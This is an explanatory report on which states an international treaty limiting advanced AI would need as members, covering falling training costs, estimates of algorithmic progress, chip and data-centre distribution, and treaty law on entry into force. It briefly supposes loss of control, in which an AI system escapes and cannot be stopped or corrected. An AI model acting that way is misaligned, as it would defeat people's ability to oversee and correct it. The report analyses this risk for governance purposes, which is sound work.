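# Falling compute costs, the growing number of states able to build advanced AI, and who must join an AI treaty

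## Why does an AI treaty's membership depend on what AI costs to build?

Several researchers and governments have proposed an international treaty on advanced AI, under which states would agree to limit, supervise or postpone the building of AI systems that could do harm on a very large scale. Like any treaty, it would bind only the states that join, so the most important members are those that could build such systems themselves. Few states can afford to do so now. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls from year to year, so more states will be able to afford it later, and a treaty that includes every capable state today may not include them all in a few years.

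As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits the building of advanced AI. The nearest thing is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. It is the first legally binding treaty on AI, but it concerns the effects of AI systems on people's privacy, equality and right to challenge decisions that a machine helped to make. The Council says it "does not regulate technology", and it leaves out national defence and most research and development. Otherwise, governments have produced statements and suggestions. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which is not a treaty. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister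 has asked the United Nations to explore a framework convention.

### How developers make an advanced model

An AI model of the relevant kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers choose a design for the network, gather an enormous body of text and other data, and start a training process that sets these numbers. The model makes predictions about the data, and the process measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating this a vast number of times. The first and longest stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on data for particular tasks, take far less computation, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal of George Washington University.

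Building advanced AI takes data, engineers, electricity and specialised chips, and the chips absorb a large share of the money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip of 2023 to 2025, at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of these chips. At that price, ten thousand cost more than $300 million, excluding buildings and power lines.

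Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on a computer. The law journal article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. An H100 chip has a top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. If it sustains 40 per cent of that, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip nearly 800 years, which is why developers use thousands of chips. Ten thousand would take about a month.

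More training compute generally yields a more capable model. The model's error on test data falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, but practical abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely add or multiply, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous ability would require, as Scher and colleagues concede when they propose limits on compute.

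The fixed-capability cost is the cost, in a given year, of building a model that matches a stated level of capability. It falls as hardware price-performance improves, so that a dollar buys more computation, and as algorithmic efficiency improves, so that developers need less computation to reach the same result.

Training costs have risen dramatically at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, because developers there have increased their use of compute faster than its price has fallen. But matching last year's best model still gets cheaper. A treaty that aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability therefore faces a growing number of states that could exceed that level, though a treaty concerned only with whoever is in the lead may not.

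### What one capable outsider can undo

Suppose every state but one agrees not to train models beyond some level, and the one outside has the money and the chips to do it. If the outsider builds a system it cannot control, or one that helps somebody design a pathogen, the members suffer too, despite having given up whatever they might have gained by building the system themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that researchers prefer international agreements to national laws largely because the harm can cross borders and states in competition may neglect safety. Another reason for international agreements is that AI chips come from a global supply chain, so a state that wants to check on others will probably need foreign help.

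Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A state outside the treaty that could build advanced AI therefore weakens the treaty even before it builds anything, because every member can foresee before signing that the outsider might do so, and has a reason to keep its own programme ready.

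How long a partial agreement would hold depends on how quickly developers outside it could catch up. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose paper contains a draft treaty, guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and left everyone else free, the next developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, and they measure the time to reach the American or Chinese position of that moment. The paper leaves open how far beyond that position superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) lies.

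A state outside the treaty can also do damage if a model built there spreads to other countries. Training is the expensive step. The finished model is a file, and using it to answer a single request takes far less computation than training it did. If a developer there publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, people in member states can use it too.

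A state that has no large stock of chips and cannot buy one could stay outside the treaty for years with little effect on anyone, unless a foreign company put a data centre there. Which states fit that description depends on the cost of chips and training runs, so the list changes as those costs fall.

### Three meanings of "must join"

When people say that a state must join a treaty, they may have any of three things in mind.

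People who say a state must join a treaty may mean that the treaty cannot enter into force without it. A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind its parties, the states that have consented to be bound. States usually consent by ratifying the treaty, a formal step that comes after signature and often requires a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. A further three months must then pass, according to a Council of Europe announcement. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed only one ratification, made on 15 May by the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council. The convention still needed four more, at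 least three of them from member states. Even if all four had arrived the next day, it could not have entered into force before 2027.

Saying that a state must join a treaty may also mean that it must bear the full duties. But a treaty can admit a state with lighter duties, such as a later deadline or fewer reports. The heavier duties in an AI treaty would presumably include opening data centres to inspectors. Requiring this of a state with no large data centres would achieve little, but there is still some value in having that state as a party because it may acquire them later.

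Or they may mean that the treaty would fail in its purpose if the state stayed away. This is quite different from failing to start. Norway, San Marino, Andorra and Uruguay have all signed the Council of Europe's convention. If those four ratified it, then together with the European Union they would bring it into force. Now imagine a treaty against training dangerous models that had the same entry clause and the same five parties. It would be perfectly valid law, and it would leave untouched the two countries where most frontier development takes place. (The United States has signed the existing convention without ratifying it. China has not signed.)

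Negotiators could have the treaty enter into force only after every state whose absence would defeat its purpose has ratified it, but any one of those states could then block the treaty by not ratifying. As advanced AI becomes cheaper to build, more states could defeat the treaty's purpose by staying out, while the entry clause would still require only the original group.

### Why no treaty can compel a state to join

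"Must" is not a legal command in any of these senses. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. Article 35 requires the non-party to accept any obligations expressly and in writing. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching article of a later convention, describes the rule as a fundamental principle of international law and notes that its drafters hardly debated it, though they argued over its consequences and exceptions.

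The rule also applies to states that never joined the Vienna Convention, such as the United States. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a short guide to the text, notes that the Convention largely wrote down existing customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open the possibility that a treaty's rule can become customary law and so bind states that haven't joined it. This route is unpromising for AI because custom usually takes years of widespread practice to form, and a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can generally avoid being bound by it.

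States can use conditions and pressure to get others to join a treaty. A state can refuse to take on duties until its rival has ratified. Members can reserve benefits for one another, such as access to chips or promises of security, and impose sanctions on a state that stays out. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state concluded under an unlawful threat or use of force, but on the usual reading it does not cover trade sanctions. Members can also stop selling chips to an outsider. This reduces what the outsider can build but places no duty on it, and it works only while the outsider needs the chips and cannot get them elsewhere.

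### Thresholds for states and thresholds for projects

A membership threshold is a measurable property of a state that determines whether the treaty needs that state as a party or which duties it bears. For example, a hypothetical clause might impose the full duties on every state with a national income above one trillion dollars. An activity threshold is a measurable property of a project that determines whether the rules apply to it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues found that most treaty proposals also rely on a training-compute threshold, though generally a lower one. The level strongly affects which models are covered. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, which puts it under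 the European threshold.

Even an activity threshold that covers every large training run doesn't settle which states need to join a treaty, because the rules apply only to runs that parties have the authority to regulate. A run of 10^27 FLOP in a non-party would break no rule. An income threshold for membership also has faults, since it would include a wealthy state with no AI industry and miss a smaller one with many data centres.

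Falling costs affect an activity threshold in two ways. When chips get cheaper, more states can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and the treaty needs more of them as members. When algorithms improve, a run under 10^25 FLOP can produce a model that would once have required more compute. The threshold is then too high, and adding members will not help unless they also agree to lower it.

### Different dangers, different members

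So far "dangerous AI" has stood for three things. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for a halt, because they think it could end in human extinction. Another is mass-casualty misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon. The third is that AI might give one state a decisive military advantage over a rival, or that fear of this might tempt the rival to strike first. Diplomats have been readier to discuss the first two. The signatories of the Paris Declaration committed to work on misuse and loss of control, and Singapore's minister listed both along with political and economic disruption, but neither list includes military advantage.

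A treaty to prevent loss of control over AI needs to include every state where someone could train a system powerful enough to escape control, because even one escape may defeat the treaty's purpose. This applies even to states with good intentions and friendly relations with the other members. Probably few states meet this condition now, but the number grows as the cost of training such a system falls.

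Preventing misuse requires more states to join the treaty, and probably to join earlier. Someone who wants a weapon can use a model that others trained, and that model may be far less capable than a superintelligence. The treaty therefore needs to include the states where developers train such models or publish their weights, even if those states are well behind the frontier.

Military advantage is relative, so two rivals can agree between themselves to limit their military AI, as long as no third state comes close enough to threaten either of them. Which states must join a treaty therefore depends on the cost of keeping up with the leaders. While that cost keeps rising, the number of states that must join need not grow much, even if older models become cheaper to copy.

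## How fast is the cost of a given AI capability falling, and who gains from it?

Cheaper computation helps both the leaders in AI and countries trying to catch up with them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of both effects. A treaty that capped AI would stop only one of them.

### From money to performance

A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware price-performance, which Pilz and colleagues write as a function f_h, turns the dollars into a compute budget b, counted in operations:

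b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns that budget into performance p:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting one function into the other gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). The money invested, i, buys computation, and the amount of computation determines performance, p. Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as a language model's error on text it has not seen. Most people care more about capabilities, such as whether the model can write working software, which are harder to measure.

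Chips and algorithms both improve over time. Suppose that reaching some level of performance costs $100 million this year. If chips come to deliver twice as many operations per dollar, the same number of operations will cost $50 million. If better algorithms also halve the number of operations required, the cost will fall to $25 million. The two gains multiply, so the total cost can fall quickly.

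Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. Through the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Through the performance effect, every developer can build a better model each year on the same budget, including the developer that already has the biggest budget.

They illustrate the two effects with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company reaches Capability X first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. But by the time the smaller company has Capability X, the large one has built something better. In the model, the large company can stay ahead indefinitely, even as the others gain capabilities that only it used to have.

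For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues first assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from each improvement, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. As they acknowledge, none of these assumptions is true, and the ways in which they are false matter for a treaty.

### The older measurements

Image recognition is one example. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. In 2021, it cost $5, at least a 200-fold drop in four years.

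The model explains this fairly well. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is a fourfold improvement over four years. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for this ImageNet score about every nine months, which is a reduction by a factor of about 40 over four years. Together, these reduce the cost by a factor of about 160.

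Language models are closer to what a treaty would cover. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is slightly less than a threefold reduction each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. "3 times a year" has been the standard figure since.

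Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020. Pilz and colleagues note that two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

### Chips became cheaper to buy and dearer to rent

The newest figures for hardware come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. It divided the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years. It barely changed until the middle of 2024, then grew at a rate that would roughly double it each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

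Some buyers get more computation per dollar than others. Nvidia made the H20, a weaker chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar spent on H20s bought about a third as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. Google's own chips gave it nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, partly because Google pays production cost while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

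These are purchase prices, and the series stops at the end of 2025. A government or company without its own data centre would probably rent, and renting became more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that the price of renting an H100 for a year had risen by 40 per cent. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* gives prices of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October customers were paying $2.74 on one index of transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53.

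Rental prices rose most for the newest chips. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that their median advertised price rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though some of the rise may reflect better chips, because the mix of chips and providers changed over that period. The median price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips of the H100's era and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones.

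Memory, which AI servers need in large quantities, also became more expensive. SemiAnalysis traced price spikes in DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage) to the same surge in demand. In late November, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that chip rents were still rising, while storage prices were moving in different directions.

In 2026, f_h got worse for anyone renting an H100, although in the model it only improves. The cause was a shortage, which is temporary but favours those who already have chips while it lasts. The Technology Express reported that on-demand capacity had sold out completely and that existing customers were holding on to theirs. A newcomer may be unable to get ten thousand chips at any reasonable price, whatever the long-run trend.

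### Algorithms: 3 times a year, or 60?

Hardware is the well-measured part. Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain, and the newer ones are mostly higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 different tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

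C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less computation. Families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b had been rising by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach the same C fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

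The weak point is k, which is estimated from three families of four models each. Using one family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while using another gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

A still higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers also wrote the draft treaty discussed earlier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures more directly how quickly other models reach a given score with less computation once one model has reached it. For each of a series of scores, Scher found the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least computation and drew a trend line through them. The computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by nearly 60 on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines ranged from about 2 to about 30,000,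 so any one of them deserves little confidence. Scher's own forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

One reader objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which made it easy for other models to be more efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the average dropped to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew that part of the objection. Other objections remained. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model may match an older one's score without being as useful. Even so, the reader's own prediction for one score implied a fall of about 13 times in the year to September 2026.

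The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure of 3 times a year covers only pre-training and describes the progress of the field as a whole. Scher measured followers, who already know that a capability can be achieved and often know roughly how. Followers can also use distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. The usual accounting leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so distillation appears as a huge gain in efficiency.

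Ho reviews the literature, including Ho's own papers, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, though Ho adds that the guess might change from one day to the next. Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 times from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

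The followers' rate is the relevant one for a treaty, because the worry is about states reproducing a capability that already exists. A factor of 3 a year therefore looks low. Relying on a factor of 60 would be rash, but 10 seems entirely possible.

### Do small developers get the same discount?

The model so far assumes that an algorithmic improvement reduces everyone's computing needs by the same proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed algorithmic improvements from a modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had small effects. At small scales, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Over eleven years, a 100-fold gain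 is about 1.5 times a year, and a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year.

They argue that much of the rest came from a few changes that save proportionally more computation in larger training runs. The most important was replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If this holds generally, developers with small budgets save proportionally less than those with large budgets, and the access effect is weaker than in the simple model.

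This should give a treaty's negotiators some comfort, but not a lot. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23. A state copying a frontier model would use 10^24 or more, well inside the range where they think the gains are large, so their result is more reassuring about individuals and small groups than about governments. It also cannot easily explain why capabilities kept improving in a year when, as Ho notes, training compute did not grow much. Ho suspects the cause was better data.

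### A billion-dollar capability

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, and hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.41 each year (doubling every two years), the cost of building that capability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.41 = 4.23 each year. A capability that costs $1 billion to build today would cost about $236 million after one year, $56 million after two years, and $13 million after three.

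The choice of hardware figure hardly matters. At 1.3 times a year, a rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, the cost after three years is $17 million. With Epoch AI's more recent 1.49, it is $11 million. The choice of algorithmic figure matters enormously, as the same calculation shows across the range of Ho's review:

| Algorithmic gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to $100 million |
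|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $355 million | $126 million | $45 million | 27 months |
| 3 times | $236 million | $56 million | $13 million | 19 months |
| 10 times | $71 million | $5 million | $360,000 | 10 months |
| 50 times | $14 million | $200,000 | $2,900 | 6 months |

The figure in the bottom right-hand corner, which implies that a capability costing a billion dollars today will cost less than a used car in three years, is not credible. It is useful to ask what would stop the cost from falling that far.

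Computation is only part of the cost. Suppose that $100 million of the original $1 billion went on engineers' pay and other costs that do not shrink. At the standard rates, the total after three years would be $112 million, almost nine times what it would be if the whole billion had gone on computation. A smaller project may need fewer engineers, but it still needs some good ones.

Chip prices can also rise. If rents go up by 40 per cent over a year while algorithms improve threefold, a cost of $1 billion falls to $467 million, about twice the predicted figure. Export controls also raise costs, since a buyer who gets a third as much computation per dollar, as with the H20, pays three times as much for the same run. If total costs fall by a factor of 4.23 a year, that buyer reaches any given cost about nine months late. The delay shrinks to five months if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

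Secrecy also affects who gains from falling costs. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the best methods stay inside a few companies, outsiders benefit from the lower costs only when an employee changes jobs, a secret leaks or somebody rediscovers the method. Pilz and colleagues thought this would widen the gap between leaders and others. Distillation and open-weight models help counter this effect, since a follower can learn a good deal from a finished model without knowing how its developer made it.

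Finally, newer reasoning models use extra computation on each question before they answer, so a state might train one cheaply but be unable to afford to run it on a large scale. This would limit a government that wanted to automate half its economy much more than a terrorist who had one question about a pathogen.

So the table is best read as describing computation alone, and its upper rows are more reliable than its lower ones. But even in the top row, the cost falls to $100 million in a little over two years.

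### Meanwhile, the frontier gets more expensive

The falling cost of a given capability does not make it cheaper to build the most advanced models. The training compute of frontier language models is growing by about 5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, about doubling every year. Total spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that its compute spending is growing by 4 times a year, although much of that money goes on running models for customers.

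*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of using a model with a fixed level of performance on standard tests falls 5- to 10-fold a year. But the price of running whatever model is at the frontier rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models get bigger and reason for longer.

If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a follower that can spend only 1/R of what the leader first spent will reach that capability log R / log g years after the leader. With g at 4.23, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the capability 1.6 years later, and one with a hundredth reaches it 3.2 years later.

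If the leader's spending on training also doubles every year while the follower's stays flat, R keeps growing. Each year of progress at the frontier then takes the follower about a year and a half to reproduce. The follower can build more each year but still falls further behind. People arguing about the spread of AI often go wrong by considering only one of these trends.

### Does the spread matter if the leaders stay ahead?

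If the most advanced developers will always have better AI than everyone else, there is a reasonable case that a treaty need only cover them.

New capabilities, including dangerous ones, will usually appear first in the models of whoever spends most, so governments that watch a few large companies should get some warning. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period". Leading companies can use this time to prepare. For example, a company whose model is good at finding software flaws could find and repair them before weaker models become good enough to exploit them.

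The case is strongest where only relative advantage matters. In stock trading, a slightly faster program takes most of the profit, and the loser gains little from having a better program than it had last year. Military competition between two leading powers is partly like this.

But many harms require only a fixed level of capability. A model good enough to guide a small group through making a dangerous virus remains good enough when somebody elsewhere builds a better one. The better model helps only if it can find a defence, which may be much harder to produce than the attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. A vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and given to several billion people. The danger therefore depends on how many people can reach the fixed level, and the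 access effect increases that number every year.

The same goes for loss of control, where a single escape may be enough. A more advanced system under friendlier control might contain the one that escaped, but relying on this would be risky, because developers cannot yet vouch for how their own systems will behave.

Relying on the leaders' warning has two further difficulties. First, some abilities are discovered only after a model is in wide use, so part of the critical period may have passed before anyone knows it has begun. Second, some dangerous models don't need much computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar tools could help in designing biological weapons. The leaders' advantage in computation has never given much protection against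 specialised models of this kind.

Pilz and colleagues recommend close oversight of the largest developers, which they say can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They also urge governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, and to be ready to slow the spread of those that are hard to defend against.

### What a freeze does to the leaders' advantage

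All of the reassuring arguments assume that the leaders keep moving. A treaty that freezes the frontier stops them.

Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, even the richest developer could gain almost nothing by spending more, while everyone else could catch up at falling cost. In their terms, a ceiling dampens the performance effect and leaves the access effect unchanged. Unlike the natural ceiling on reading digits, a treaty's legal ceiling would apply at a level where more computation would still have made the models better.

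Suppose the parties to a treaty freeze AI at a level that costs $1 billion to reach. With costs falling by a factor of 4.23 a year, any state able to spend $100 million on computation could reach that level after 19 months, and any state able to spend $10 million could reach it after a little over three years. Without the treaty, those states would have caught up to that level on the same dates, but the leaders would by then have had much better models. Under the treaty, the leaders no longer have better models, though they can still run many more copies, which helps somewhat with defence. Any outsider that continues past the treaty's limit would take the lead.

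A freeze could still be a good idea. If the systems above the ceiling are the ones that could kill everybody, the purpose of the freeze is to give up an advantage in building them. But on these figures, more states would have to join within two or three years.

A freeze might also slow the fall in costs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured progress came from using more and more computation, a halt to larger training runs should remove some of that progress. Followers would also have no new frontier models to distil, though they could still distil the old ones, which are all they need to reach the ceiling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks a halt would not last more than a few months unless governments also restricted some AI research.

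A ceiling on training compute, the usual proposal, fixes b in the model, but performance, p = f_a(b), keeps rising as algorithms improve. Barnett extrapolates this trend to the point where one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before then, even states that are not rich would matter to a treaty.

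## How many states could build advanced AI, and how will that number change?

The public record of who has trained large models is incomplete. It lists only American developers above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, developers from four states above 10^25, and developers from nineteen states above 10^23. A treaty must also account for states that could afford to train a large model but never have, and the number of these states grows every year.

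### What developers have already trained

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the most detailed public one, had 33 entries by the middle of 2025. By developer headquarters, 26 are American, four Chinese, two French and one Saudi. The French and Saudi entries are uncertain. Epoch AI puts Metabrain, from the oil company Aramco, and the first Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and rates both estimates as low-precision. Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25, is somewhat more likely to be above it. Epoch AI also could not rule out 22 other models that probably fell short.

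xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) are the only models on the list above 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. But frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so developers have almost certainly done larger runs since Grok 4 appeared in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of their leading models and datasets. A Chinese company could also have passed 10^26 FLOP without outsiders knowing.

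Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. South Korea's A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at once and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS. That comes to 6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. On their developers' published figures, Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes to about 4 × 10^24 and Switzerland's Apertus to about 6 × 10^24. Including the four states above 10^25, at least seven states, and probably a few more, have passed 10^24 FLOP.

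*Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (Our World in Data, 2025), which uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, lists the nineteen states with models above 10^23 FLOP. They are Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States, with a separate entry for Hong Kong. A training run of this size can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, so the data include developers far behind the frontier. A model counts once for each country where its authors' institutions are based, and the data may miss models that developers keep secret.

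Advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

### Where the chips are

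A state that has built no large models may still have the chips to train one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. It counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

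These figures come from Epoch AI's register of large computing clusters, which is a small sample. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips totaled 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about twelve times the total for the clusters counted here. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing infrastructure is public.

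Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production. It reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The remaining 18 per cent is nearly twice the rest of the world's share in the cluster data. If that share held at the end of 2025, other countries had about 3 million H100-equivalents. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 160,000 H100s for three months, assuming they sustain 40 per cent of their top speed. In theory, other countries had enough chips for nearly twenty such runs at once, but the chips were spread across many countries and mostly used for other work.

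Customs records are also incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is a likely explanation, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity by the end of 2025.

The number of data centres is an even worse measure of a state's AI capacity. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but warns that these counts ignore size. Germany has more data centres than China but not more AI capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a single site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine times the figure above for the whole G7 outside the United States. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since become the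 world's largest AI data centre. Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, but that is still around 50,000 H100-equivalents or more, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries by the AI chips in their public clouds, which anyone can rent. It separates countries with chips suited to training from those whose chips are better suited to running finished models, and calls countries with neither a "Compute Desert". A later count, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in the public clouds of 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Such maps leave out private clusters and government facilities because data on them is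 often unavailable, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. This is a serious omission for a treaty, since a government that wanted to hide its AI development would use its own facilities.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who uses it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and some of it is abroad. Current American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, and Epoch AI leaves this rented capacity out of its smuggling estimates. A company in one state can therefore train a model in a second state on chips that belong to a company from a third. Negotiators would have to decide which of the three states must join the treaty, and it would probably be safest to include them all.

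### Who could pay?

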